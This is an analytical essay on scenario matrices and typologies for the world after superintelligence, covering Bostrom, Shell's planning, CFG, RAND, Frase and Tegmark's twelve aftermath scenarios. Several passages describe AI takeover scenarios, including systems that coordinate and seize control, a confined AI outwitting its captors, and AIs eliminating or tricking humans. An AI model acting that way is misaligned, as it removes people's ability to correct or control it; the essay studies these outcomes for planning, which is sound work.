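# Scenario matrices and typologies of the world after superintelligence

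## What a scenario set is and what it is for

A scenario set is a small group of futures, each described in some detail, that represents a much larger range of possible futures. Military analysts and oil-company planners developed the practice in the decades after the Second World War. Since about 2000, philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Some have looked well beyond the usual planning horizon, to the kinds of world that could follow once machines far surpass people at thinking.

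Superintelligence is an AI, or a system of AIs, far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) includes strategic thinking, scientific analysis and technological creativity among these tasks. The aftermath is the lasting state of the world after somebody builds superintelligence or humanity permanently prevents it. Permanent prevention would be difficult because, as Bostrom points out, a renunciation of technology would have to hold in every country, and against every underground movement, for tens of thousands of years. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group wants or values. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own position. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gives a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence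 as examples, so a singleton need not be tyrannical or uniform. In a multipolar world, several independent powers, human or AI, persist and none can overrule the rest.

### Exploring several futures and forecasting one

Suppose the owner of a café opposite a hospital must decide whether to sign a ten-year lease. Her takings have grown by 3% a year, so she could forecast that they will probably keep growing at that rate. If the hospital moves away, the forecast will fail just when she needs it. She could instead describe two futures, one with the hospital and one without, and work out whether she could pay the rent in each, without having to know which will come true. She may find that a lease with a break clause would work in both futures at a small extra cost, which she could not have learned by refining the 3% figure.

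Whether the hospital moves is a critical uncertainty, an open question whose answer would change her future greatly and which she cannot now predict. The term comes from strategic foresight and risk management (Taylor 2024, *Reflections on critical uncertainties in biofutures*). When she uses the question to sort possible futures, it becomes an axis, with two or more possible answers. If she adds a second axis, such as whether a coffee chain opens next door, the yes-or-no answers combine to give four futures. A grid of this kind with every cell written up is a scenario matrix.

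Some things will be the same in all four cells, such as a rent rise already in the contract. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell, called these predetermined elements. *Scenarios* (Wack 1985) gives the example of a monsoon over the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can be sure that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, and three or four days later at Allahabad, further downstream.

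So scenario sets differ from forecasts only in degree. Bostrom makes this point against writers who hold that preparing for the future doesn't require accurate prediction. Ruling out even one future is a prediction of sorts, and so is calling one future more likely than another. The café owner, for example, made a forecast about earthquakes, probably a good one, when she left them out of her set.

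Futures researchers have disagreed for decades about what a scenario is. To try to settle the question, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 passages containing "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that define the word, and grouped their most common terms. In their composite definition, a scenario is roughly a story or narrative description of a possible and plausible future, shaped by forces outside its users' control, and prepared as one of a set whose members differ in meaningful ways. They conclude that the field's complaints of confusion are exaggerated. However, their sources came mainly from one tradition, which grew out of Shell's work, so some of the agreement they found is probably due to that selection.

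Writers disagree about whether a scenario is a course of events or a final state, and the difference matters for AI. According to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, early developers of the method, used "scenario" for a course of events with its turning points and "image of the future" for a final state. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) lists the blurring of this distinction among the common confusions in the literature. Several of the best-known schemes for the aftermath of superintelligence describe only end states, without the events that led to them, so they contain no scenarios in Kahn and Wiener's sense. The looser usage has prevailed, and there is little point in fighting it, but a description of an end state supports different conclusions from a description of the events leading to it.

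### From war planning to the long-term future

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. In Italian commedia dell'arte, it covered the plot and the backstage instructions that kept the performance running. Kahn adopted it at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military, where he was dividing the possibility of nuclear war into contingencies and ladders of escalation. According to an account that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the label because Hollywood's newer word, "screenplay", lacked dignity, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

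Shell adopted Kahn's approach after its own planning failed. Its 1965 planning system covered six years and was based on existing trends continuing, while a separate study looking ahead to the year 2000 concluded that oil would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, then at the French subsidiary, experimented with two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep its oil regime or liberalise it. The four resulting scenarios were of little use because, Wack writes, combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers could not act on a later set of four either, although it was internally consistent and covered a wide range.

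The work improved when the planners studied what each actor in the oil market wanted. No producing country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the proceeds, so none had a motive to pump as much as the consuming countries' growth required. In 1972 the team presented one family of scenarios with a supply disruption and another with enough oil. They nicknamed one scenario in the second family "three miracles". One of the miracles was that exploration would succeed in every oil province at once, though Shell's exploration staff gave each province only a 30% chance. If the chances were independent, the probability of success in even three provinces would be less than 3%.

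The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than the scenarios had placed it. By then, Wack admits, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the work. Wack ran the department and doesn't compare Shell with a similar company, so his account should be weighed with that in mind. It is also in tension with the view, expressed in Harvard Business Review (2013), that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. Wack's team declined to forecast the date or size of the price rise, but by 1973 they treated the rise itself as certain, and much of the exercise's fame comes from their having been right about it.

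Bostrom's papers of the 2000s moved the practice to a far longer timescale. The paper of 2002 dealt with existential risks, those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom located them with a grid that crossed a risk's scope (personal, local or global) with its intensity (endurable or terminal), which makes six cells, and existential risks fill the global and terminal one. He then divided that cell with a list:

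- Bangs are relatively sudden extinctions.
- Crunches leave humans alive but permanently unable to reach posthumanity, a condition radically beyond the present human one.
- Shrieks reach posthumanity, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers begin with a posthuman civilisation that gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

The later paper also covers good futures and has four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Each family is in effect a different shape of the curve that plots the level of technological development against time.

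### Exclusive and exhaustive

The classes in a classification should be mutually exclusive, so that no case fits two of them, and jointly exhaustive, so that every case fits at least one. The University of Copenhagen's *Typology* page quotes this requirement from the methodologist Alberto Marradi, who reserves the word "typology" for schemes that apply several criteria at once. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) defines typologies more broadly as organised systems of types, and writers on AI use the word more loosely still, for any list of named kinds of outcome. Marradi observes that many scholars propose lists of types without stating their criteria, leaving readers to infer them.

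If the café owner sorts her futures into "a chain opens next door" and "the hospital leaves", the classes are not exclusive, because both could happen. If she sorts them into "the hospital stays as it is" and "the hospital leaves", the classes are not exhaustive, because the hospital might stay and halve its staff.

A precise yes-or-no question passes both tests, since every future falls on exactly one side of it. The European think tank CFG built its 2025 set of AI scenarios for policymakers on nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. Some of the questions are precise. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Others are vaguer. "Scalable alignment" holds if a known method robustly ensures that AI systems share their developer's goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback,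 but people could disagree about what counts as "robustly".

Another way to make a scheme exhaustive is to add a category for everything else. Bostrom listed "something unforeseen" under each of his four kinds of disaster because he thought it would be foolish to assume that anyone had already imagined every serious risk. These entries cover only futures that fit one of the four classes. On a literal reading of the definitions, a human civilisation that never becomes posthuman and dwindles to nothing over ten thousand years fits none of them, because there is no sudden disaster, human life does not continue, and no posthuman civilisation ever arises.

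Scenarios meant to be mutually exclusive can overlap when a world changes over time. A world that collapses three times and then breaks through to posthumanity looks like recurrent collapse to anyone living before the breakthrough. Bostrom argues that recurrent collapse is unlikely to last forever. If every cycle carries a 1% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, the chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is below 1%. The pattern can continue indefinitely only if the chance of such an ending shrinks fast enough from cycle to cycle. This is one reason to define the aftermath as a lasting state, although "lasting" then needs a timescale.

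A scheme can fail both tests and still help a planner. For the 1973 scenarios, Wack's team sorted governments' likely responses to an oil shock into two archetypes, reliance on market forces and state direction. The team expected every country to mix the two, with West Germany leaning towards the market and France towards the state. This is a poor classification of countries, but it let Shell's national companies think through price rises, taxes and fuel rules under each tendency and then judge the mixture in their own country. CFG gave up exhaustiveness on purpose. Its team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten archetypes. The discarded combinations included worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG left these out because it judged the misuse cases more relevant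 to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. That choice is reasonable in a briefing for policymakers but would be a serious error in an estimate of how likely misuse is.

Some methodologists distrust typologies. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan complained of his colleagues' "addiction to typology", and Hubert Blalock thought that named categories hide the several dimensions they combine. Collier and colleagues reply that numerical scales depend on categories too, since counting the voters in a district requires first deciding who is a voter. That is right, but Blalock's worry still applies to scenarios of the future. A scenario labelled "utopia" may combine wealth, freedom and survival, and there are no actual cases to show whether the three occur together.

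### What people use scenario sets for

How much a failed test matters depends on the scenario set's purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether their user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Four purposes recur in the literature on superintelligence, and authors do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

The oldest use of a scenario set is to widen thinking. Wack came to see managers' mental models as his target, and judged a scenario by whether it changed them. Gaps and overlaps between scenarios do little harm to this use, but vividness can, because people tend to find a familiar story plausible. Bostrom calls this good-story bias, and suggests giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

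Testing a policy means checking how one plan would fare in several worlds. Shell had its main refining and marketing companies check their strategies against two disruption scenarios and use a third, in which the world muddles through, as a sensitivity check. A government could test a proposed AI licensing law the same way, first in a world where one developer leads by a year and then in one where ten are level. It does no harm if the worlds overlap, but leaving one out matters a great deal if the policy would fail there.

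People can also use scenario sets to express preferences, by comparing the worlds and choosing the one they would rather live in. *The Futures Toolkit*, a British government manual, lists visioning, scenarios and policy stress-testing as separate tools, which is a sensible distinction. A world can be improbable and still worth asking people about. However, descriptions that subtly favour one option will bias the answers.

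A scenario set must pass both tests if it is used to divide up probability. Bostrom describes a method for estimating humanity's prospects: assign a probability to each way of failing, add these up, and subtract the total from one. Suppose two failures have a 20% chance each and a 10% chance of occurring together. The sum is 40%, but the true chance of at least one failure is 30%, so the method understates the prospect of success. If the list also leaves out a failure with a separate 15% chance, the method overstates it instead. Bostrom thinks it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. He calls this a subjective opinion and bases it partly on indirect arguments, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life.

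### The two disputes

Writers on the aftermath of superintelligence disagree about what form a scenario set should take. Some cross two uncertainties to get four worlds, while CFG chose nine questions because it thought two axes were too few. Others describe a range of societies vividly, grade outcomes from very good to very bad, or draw branching paths. Bostrom offers an argument for going straight to end states. Nobody may know where a traveller is an hour after she sets out, but it may be predictable that she will have arrived after five hours. The case for branching paths assumes instead that the outcome depends on the path taken.

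Writers also disagree about whether to divide the worlds by how many powers there are, by whether humans or AIs are in control, or by whom an aligned AI serves. For example, an elected world government and an AI that has taken all power from humanity are both singletons, so they belong in the same category if worlds are divided by the number of powers, but at opposite ends of the scheme if they are divided by who is in control.

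## Scenarios built from two critical uncertainties

The café owner reached her four futures by crossing two yes-or-no questions. Governments and companies do the same on a larger scale, usually with a method called intuitive logics. It has that name because participants work out what causes what by discussion and judgement, without a formal model. The method grew out of the work at Shell, and Peter Schwartz, a consultant who had worked there, did much to spread it.

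### The procedure

Published versions divide the work differently but follow roughly the same order. Suppose an education ministry must decide how many teachers to train.

1. Fix the question and the horizon. The ministry asks how many teachers its schools will need in 2040.
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could push the answer up or down. Participants usually write their own lists before they work as a group. The ministry's list includes the birth rate, how well children learn from AI tutors, parents' trust in the tutors, press coverage of them, and the price of school meals.
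3. Group the forces that move together, and give each group two extreme but still plausible outcomes. Parents' trust and press coverage belong together as "acceptance of AI tutors". Either most families welcome the tutors or most refuse them.
4. Rank the groups by impact and by uncertainty. School meals have little impact. The birth rate matters a great deal, but every pupil who will be over fourteen in 2040 has already been born, so much of its effect is predetermined.
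5. Pick two groups that rank high on both counts. The ministry picks how well children learn from AI tutors and whether families accept them.
6. Cross the two and write a story for each of the four cells, explaining how that world came about and what it is like.
7. Derive signposts, which are early signs that one story is coming true. The ministry could track exam results in schools that use AI tutors, and the share of families who opt out.

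FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide adapted from Schwartz's book, adds a discussion before the search for signposts. Participants say which scenario they find most probable and which they prefer. Asking both questions together lets people notice when they call a future likely because they want it.

Defining the ends of an axis is harder than it looks. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises making them clear and specific, but its own example runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "slow, uneven adoption", which leaves no place for adoption that is rapid but uneven.

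The ranking by uncertainty usually rests on the group's own judgement, but a survey can check it. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a 2026 project of the American think tank CFR, Brandt and Segal crossed two questions about 2035: whether a few actors or dozens could build the most advanced AI, and whether countries would govern AI by common rules or each by its own. They then collected 362 responses to each question on a scale from zero to one hundred, mostly from foreign policy experts.

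Respondents were split on the number of actors, as planners want for an axis: 46% expected concentration, 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% placed themselves near the middle. They agreed more on governance, where more than 80% put the chance of common rules in the lower half of the scale. By the standards of intuitive logics, fragmented governance is therefore closer to a predetermined element than to a critical uncertainty, and fewer than a fifth of respondents expect the futures in the two cells with common rules. Those cells may still be worth developing, because the experts could be wrong. The sample was also skewed. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of the oldest group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

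### The case for the matrix

*Scenario Building*, a note in the foresight journal Futuribles, lists speed, flexibility and diverse groups among the hallmarks of the matrix, and adds that planners often use it to check that a policy holds up in a range of environments. People with no training in modelling can produce four outlines in a workshop. The scenarios are also easy to remember, because anyone who forgets them can rebuild their outlines from the two uncertainties.

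A more important advantage is that someone has to write up every cell, including those nobody would have chosen. If the ministry's officials picked their own stories, they would probably write one in which AI tutors work and families are happy, and another in which the tutors fail and families reject them. With the matrix, they must also describe a world in which families love the tutors but children learn little from them. This may be the worst of the four for the ministry, because parents would be asking it to close the classrooms their children need.

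Unlike a list of separate risks, crossing the questions also shows when the answer to one changes how much the other matters. If families refuse AI tutors, the ministry needs about as many teachers whether the tutors are good or bad, so the tutors' quality affects hiring only if families accept them.

Crossing two uncertainties doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn something, as Wack found in France. Studying what each actor wants improved his later scenarios, but a workshop can easily skip that step.

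### Grid or frames

In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) point out that researchers call the matrix the standard approach to scenario planning, although planners, even those of the same school, use it in two distinct ways.

Some writers use the matrix to generate scenarios. They choose the axes first, then deduce each world from its position on them. Others use the cells to frame scenarios. They may already have draft stories or research about the future, and the two axes help them arrange this material and bring out the contrasts.

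The choice affects what a reader can conclude. With a grid, a reader can fairly ask whether each story follows from its position, and an empty cell is a fault. With frames, the stories can draw on far more than two uncertainties, but the axes no longer explain why these stories were chosen over others, and a different pair of axes might suit them just as well. Ramirez and Wilkinson find the method's simplicity attractive but partly illusory, and want planners to make the choice knowingly. The finished diagram looks the same either way, so readers have to find out how the team worked.

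### Grids: refusal and automation

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published an essay that is a grid in the strict sense. Its author wrote it in November 2023, in answer to a question about life in 2040, and began with two critical uncertainties. Can people see the part that AI plays in their lives and, ideally, choose how to use it? And can an AI system recognise that an instruction would lead it to break the law or violate human rights, and refuse? The second question comes from American military training, which teaches service members to refuse illegal orders. Four worlds follow:

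- In "Careful Choices", both people and AI systems can refuse. The essay considers this the healthiest outcome.
- In "AI as Infrastructure", only people can. AI systems resemble today's corporations, which are influential but largely subject to human choices and human biases.
- In "Angel on the King's Shoulder", only the AI systems can. The public has little say, but rulers use AI as an ethical guide or monitor.
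- In "And Then It Got Worse", neither can. The essay finds this close to conditions in the 2020s.

"Angel on the King's Shoulder" shows why grids are useful. Few people would set out to imagine a dictatorship restrained by its own machines, but combining answers to the two questions produces one. The axis about people works less well because it combines whether people can see how AI governs them with whether they have a choice about it. A world in which everyone knows exactly how AI governs them and nobody can opt out has no clear place on the grid. The placement of the 2020s is also debatable. Chatbots already declined some requests in 2023, so the placement is right only if refusal requires a judgement about consequences.

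Peter Frase, an editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin, built another grid in *Four Futures*, an essay from the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests. He assumed automation would advance until the economy needed no human labour. He asked whether resources would be abundant or scarce, and whether society would be equal or hierarchical.

Equality with abundance gives what Frase calls communism. People work only at what they find fulfilling. They still compete for esteem, but a famous musician can't turn her fame into political influence, as a rich person can with money today. Hierarchy with abundance gives "rentism". Machines can make anything, but the owners of the designs charge a fee for every copy. Customers need an income to pay these fees, but few jobs remain outside design, marketing, litigation and security.

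Equality with scarcity gives socialism. Everyone receives a wage as a human right, which buys permission to use a certain amount of energy and materials. The state therefore plans consumption, whereas Soviet planners mostly planned production. Hierarchy with scarcity gives "exterminism". Workers have always had some protection because the rich needed them. Once machines do the work and there isn't enough for everyone, the rich first retreat behind walls and may eventually kill the poor.

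Frase gives a mechanism that leads from each position on the grid to its world, as a grid should allow. His later book, *Four futures* (Frase, 2016), kept the four combinations as its chapters. But two of the other worlds may turn into communism. Frase asks why rentism wouldn't do so, since the owners could already have whatever they want, and answers that they might value power over others for its own sake. Exterminism is even less stable. If the rich did kill everyone else, the survivors might be few enough to live in abundance and on roughly equal terms, which would be a small and terrible version of communism. Frase calls the four worlds ideal types and concedes that both axes are scales.

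### Frames: CFG and RAND

The Centre for Future Generations' public page *The future of AI* presents its five scenarios as based on two variables. The first is whether AI progress is fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. The second is whether development is centralised under a single dominant actor or spread across several competing ones.

CFG built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions rather than from these two axes, which help readers find their way around the results. It chose the questions from a list of 25 parameters. It dropped those it judged too far upstream, such as a public backlash, which matters mainly through its effects on other parameters, and those too far downstream, such as job losses, which mostly follow from what AI can do. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the set, calls the method morphological analysis, which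 starts by listing all the combinations of answers.

The five scenarios fit the four cells only loosely. In Big AI, a few firms dominate, which is neither a single dominant actor nor open competition. Plateau has two endings, depending on whether an enormous training run in 2027 disappoints or succeeds, so progress, which was supposed to place the whole scenario in one cell, also separates its endings. Other endings came from reviewers. The draft arms-race scenario led to acute conflict, but several experts thought a long stand-off was more plausible, so CFG kept both.

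*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) presents a matrix of eight futures. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. The matrix crosses two ways of developing AGI, centralised and decentralised, with four geopolitical outcomes: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

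The team developed the eight scenarios from a smaller set of drafts, which it showed to 26 experts in interviews before the matrix existed. One draft described a renaissance under strict controls, another described a halt, and a third covered several ways governance could fail. The interviewees repeatedly raised centralisation as a cause, and disliked treating the outcome as a simple American win or loss. A draft in which AGI achieves dominance resembles the final "AGI Coup", and a draft in which non-state groups create a "neo-medieval" disorder resembles "The Wild Frontier".

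Other scenarios seem to have been written more to fill the matrix. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" fills the cell for centralised development that comes to a halt. In it, China fears a permanent American lead and may move against Taiwan. The story ends with the danger of war, before anything has clearly stopped AGI.

The matrix also departs from intuitive logics by using an outcome as an axis. Planners normally cross two causes and work out the result in each scenario. Here, each scenario pairs a kind of development with a result, and the planner has to explain how the first could lead to the second. This helps a government that wants to know how decentralised AGI could strengthen its rivals. But because the kind of development partly determines the outcome, the axes are not fully independent, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledge.

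### Where the stories stop

Several of these sets end too early to describe an aftermath. CFG's Plateau and Big AI stories finish in 2029, and its numerical projections run to 2032 at the latest. Brandt and Segal's survey extends to 2035. The essay on refusal stops at 2040, and none of its worlds requires AGI, though it briefly speculates about people partnering with machines or being cared for by them. These horizons suit people who must make decisions soon, but a world described for 2030 may not last.

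A matrix without a date can also describe a temporary world. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Feldman consider a future in which superintelligence is possible, rivals find it hard to copy, and China isn't racing to build it. They expect China would probably start racing immediately if the United States succeeded, so the scenario describes the period before a new contest.

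Neither Frase nor Pavel and colleagues date their scenarios. Frase intends his worlds as end states, but he assumes full automation and does not discuss machines that outthink people. Of Pavel and colleagues' eight RAND futures, "The Corked Bottle" is plainly provisional, since America and China have signed a treaty restricting AGI and both are evading it. "The AGI Coup" comes closer to an aftermath, because people can no longer switch off the systems that rule them.

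### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know what lasting order could follow superintelligence, and whether to support a single international project to build it. Its planners set their horizon at a century after superintelligence arrives, rather than at a calendar date, because nobody knows when it will arrive.

The planners list driving forces, including the cost of training AI, the ease of stealing it, the balance between attack and defence, and the reliability of methods for aligning it. After grouping and ranking these, they choose two questions. Does one power remain, or do many? Are the values of the most powerful AI systems aligned with what their principals want? A principal is the person, group or set of values that an aligned AI serves. The planners then name each of the four resulting cells.

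| | Values aligned | Values not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | Single steward | Machine monopoly |
| **Many powers** | Balance of powers | Machine rivalry |

In the single-steward world, one agency directs the strongest AI, and the AI does what the agency wants. Wars between great powers end because there is no rival left to fight. Almost everything depends on the agency's character, because nobody outside it can force a change. "The New '90s", one of the futures that Pavel and colleagues describe, is a partial example. The American government takes direct control of AGI because the technology favours attackers, and other countries trail by more than a year. This is not yet a singleton, because those countries could still catch up.

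In the balance-of-powers world, several states or companies each have an AI that serves them faithfully, and none can overrule the rest. They trade and sign treaties, and their AI systems may be very good at finding agreements. But war is still possible, since a loyal AI will help its principal attack. In the corresponding RAND future, a coalition of democracies leads while China and others also have AGI, and peace depends on defensive uses keeping up with offensive ones. If attack became much easier at any point in the century, one power might conquer the others, leaving the world with a single steward.

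In the machine monopoly, an AI with goals that no human chose can prevent any challenge to its position. In one example, "The AGI Coup", a few companies build AGI hastily, and the resulting systems coordinate, make themselves indispensable and take over. These systems count as one power as long as they act together. Most of humanity survives in this scenario, but the cell also includes human extinction. In either case, people cannot correct the outcome.

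In the machine rivalry, many AI systems pursue goals that nobody chose, and none can overrule the rest. People might survive by making themselves useful to one system against another, or the competition might consume the land and energy they need. The nearest RAND future is "The Wild Frontier", in which states, companies and non-state groups all run AGI and some of it malfunctions dangerously. The resemblance is only partial because much of that AGI still serves whoever deployed it. The planners will therefore have to write most of the rivalry scenario themselves, which is some evidence that they needed the matrix to think of it.

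If alignment works, a single project removes the danger that rival AI powers will go to war, but puts everyone under one authority. If alignment fails, a single project could give one system control of everything, with no one strong enough to resist it. Separate projects might leave someone able to resist, but would also give alignment more chances to fail. So the government needs a view on alignment before it decides whether to back a single project. It might support shared research now and postpone a full merger until the evidence improves. Its signposts would be how many months ahead the strongest developer is, and whether advanced models keep showing goals in tests that their developers didn't intend.

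### The worlds inside a cell

The planners set many questions aside to get a grid this simple. Suppose they had kept four more yes-or-no questions: whether wealth is widely shared, whether most people are still biological, whether the AI systems can suffer, and whether anyone has settled beyond the solar system. With the two axes, that makes six questions and 2^6, or 64, combinations of answers. Each cell fixes only two of the six answers, so it includes 2^4, or 16, different worlds. Four stories describe 4 of the 64 worlds, about 6%.

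Worlds in the same cell can be very different. The single-steward cell, for example, contains worlds with one power and aligned AI. In one of them, an elected council shares out the wealth, and none of its machines can suffer. In another, a hereditary ruler keeps the wealth and runs billions of suffering digital workers across many star systems. Readers who see only the first example will probably remember the cell as the good one.

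A cell fixes only two uncertainties, but a writer who turns it into a story has to settle at least some of the others. Readers may then credit the axes with effects that come from these additional choices. "The New '90s" and the coalition of democracies occupy neighbouring cells and both empower the United States, so they should differ only in how centralised AI development is. But Pavel and colleagues also make AI favour attackers in only one of them, and make America much more self-reliant in "The New '90s". Comparing the two scenarios therefore doesn't isolate the effect of centralisation.

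Each additional yes-or-no axis halves the number of possible worlds that each scenario stands for, but doubles the number of scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman use three axes: whether AI advances to superintelligence or levels off for an extended period, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China races to the frontier. This gives eight scenarios. If six such questions mattered, there would be 64 possible worlds, and each scenario would stand for eight of them. Sullivan and Feldman accept that they could have added more axes or treated each as a spectrum, and they suggest that policymakers think in probabilities along each one. They also look for priorities that most of the eight scenarios share, such as computing power, research, talent and energy.

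The count of 64 can overstate the problem. Answers to the six questions may be correlated, so that some combinations hardly ever occur. The 16 worlds in a cell may also be alike in every respect that matters to a particular decision. For example, a treaty on data centres today depends little on whether anyone has settled other star systems a century after superintelligence. A matrix is detailed enough for a decision if the best and worst worlds in each cell would lead its user to the same choice.

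The worked example fails that test because its single-steward scenario covers both an elected council and a hereditary ruler. A government would gladly join a project that put the council in charge, but would fight one that put the ruler in charge.

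## Tegmark's twelve aftermath scenarios

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes twelve possible societies after superintelligence in "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", the fifth chapter of his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He starts from the societies themselves rather than from the cells of a matrix, whose names don't show what life would be like in each. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis*, Tegmark explores the advantages and drawbacks of each society without arguing that any of them will happen.

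SuperSummary sorts the worlds into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence, and the consultancy Innovation Vista uses similar groups. These groups overlap, since one world has a superintelligence that lives alongside humans in order to prevent any other superintelligence, and so fits both the first group and the third. Sorting the worlds by whether superintelligence exists and whether humans exist avoids this overlap. Six worlds have both, two have only superintelligence, three have only humans, and one has neither.

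### Worlds with superintelligence and humans

In the **libertarian utopia**, humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and several superintelligences live side by side. Property rights keep the peace, according to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Tegmark cofounded. People can mix with very different minds and have experiences that nobody has today. SuperSummary reports inequality as the drawback. The arrangement may also be unstable, because humans couldn't enforce their property rights against a superintelligence. The superintelligences would have to respect human property willingly or force one another to respect it.

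In the **benevolent dictator** world, a single AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people approve because the AI has eliminated crime, disease and poverty. It has no rival and little opposition, so the arrangement could last. Tegmark objects that humans no longer take an active part in shaping their future.

The **protector god** is nearly omniscient and omnipotent, and it also wants people to be happy. But it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. One drawback is that their freedom is an illusion. Another is that the AI would probably have to let some preventable harm happen to stay hidden, because a world in which no child ever drowned would reveal it.

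The **gatekeeper** is a superintelligence whose goal is to stop anyone from creating another one while otherwise interfering as little as possible. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and there are cyborgs, but technological progress has permanently stalled. This world is stable by design, and humans stay in charge of their future, except that they can never remove the ban on other superintelligences, even benevolent ones. SuperSummary calls that limit both the upside and the downside, depending on the reader's perspective.

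In the **enslaved god** world, humans confine a superintelligence and make it produce technology and wealth, which its controllers can use well or badly. Tegmark writes that some AI researchers aim for this by default, but he has several objections. In a 2018 TED talk (transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*), he recalled Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and doubted that humans are wise enough to handle so much power. He also mentioned moral qualms about enslaving a superior mind. The AI might outwit its captors and take over. According to the book, a confined AI would also produce less advanced technology than a free one. This world lasts only as long as the AI stays confined and its controllers remain good. Even a small yearly risk of escape becomes a near certainty over enough years, as with the repeated risk in Bostrom's recurrent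 collapse.

The **zookeeper** is an omnipotent AI that keeps some humans alive. They are comfortable but permanently confined, and they lament their fate. The arrangement lasts unless the AI changes its mind. *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose's review of Tegmark's book, compares these humans to horses after the invention of the combustion engine, when people kept some as show animals. Tegmark notes that the American horse population fell by almost 90% between 1915 and 1960, so the AI might keep few humans. Innovation Vista lists the zookeeper among the friendly AIs that want to coexist with people, which is a very loose use of "friendly" for an AI that keeps people confined.

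### Worlds where superintelligence replaces humans

In the **conquerors** scenario, AIs take control, decide that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and get rid of them by a method humans don't understand. SuperSummary adds that this could happen without any such decision, if the AIs' goals had no place for people. In the talk, Tegmark compares this to the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct without hating it, because they were smarter and had other goals. Extinction is a stable outcome because nobody is left to reverse it.

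In the **descendants** scenario, AIs also replace humans, but give them a graceful exit. In SuperSummary's account, the AIs kill nobody but don't allow people to have children, so people raise robotic babies instead. Humans come to see the machines as worthy heirs, as parents might see a child who achieves what they could only dream of. Once the last human has died, the outcome is as permanent as in the conquerors scenario.

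Tegmark told his TED audience that some of his colleagues would be content with this outcome. He asked how anyone would know that the AIs had really adopted humanity's best values, and weren't unconscious machines tricking people into seeing them as humanlike. He also asked whether people who don't want human extinction should have a say. The second question is harder for supporters, because even if everyone knew the machines were conscious and kind, a majority that wanted a graceful exit would still be forcing it on the rest.

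### Worlds without superintelligence

In the **egalitarian utopia**, humans, cyborgs and uploads live peacefully without private property. Everyone has a guaranteed income and free access to software. This world resembles the one Frase calls communism. Innovation Vista says there is no superintelligence because people lack incentives to build one. That is a weak barrier, since people also build things out of curiosity. Tegmark himself objects that this world is inherently unstable and may produce a superintelligence anyway, which would make it a stage on the way to another aftermath.

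In the **1984** scenario, named after George Orwell's novel, a human-run surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. The surveillance makes life oppressive, but it also enforces the ban, as long as it covers every territory.

In the **reversion** world, humanity returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. Bostrom's doubts about a lasting worldwide renunciation of technology apply here, especially since any group that resumed using it would gain an enormous advantage.

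Tegmark objects to every world that stays near today's level of technology. In his talk he called low-tech "suicide from a cosmic perspective", because sooner or later an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill everyone, when better technology could have prevented it. The argument is sound over millions of years but weaker over ten thousand, because the largest natural disasters are rare. A person could reasonably accept a reversion for a few centuries to avoid a larger risk from machines.

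In the **self-destruction** scenario, humanity kills itself before building superintelligence, for example with nuclear or biological weapons in a climate crisis. Tegmark calls this "omnicide" and points to the number of hydrogen bombs that already exist.

### The case for a list

Most matrices would put the benevolent dictator and the protector god in the same cell, because each is a single superintelligence that wants people to be happy and that nobody can challenge. They differ in whether people know who rules them. Some readers will prefer the dictator because it is honest, and others will prefer the god because they would feel free. Many will have had no opinion until they read the two descriptions side by side. A planner who started from axes would have had to think of this difference beforehand to separate the two scenarios.

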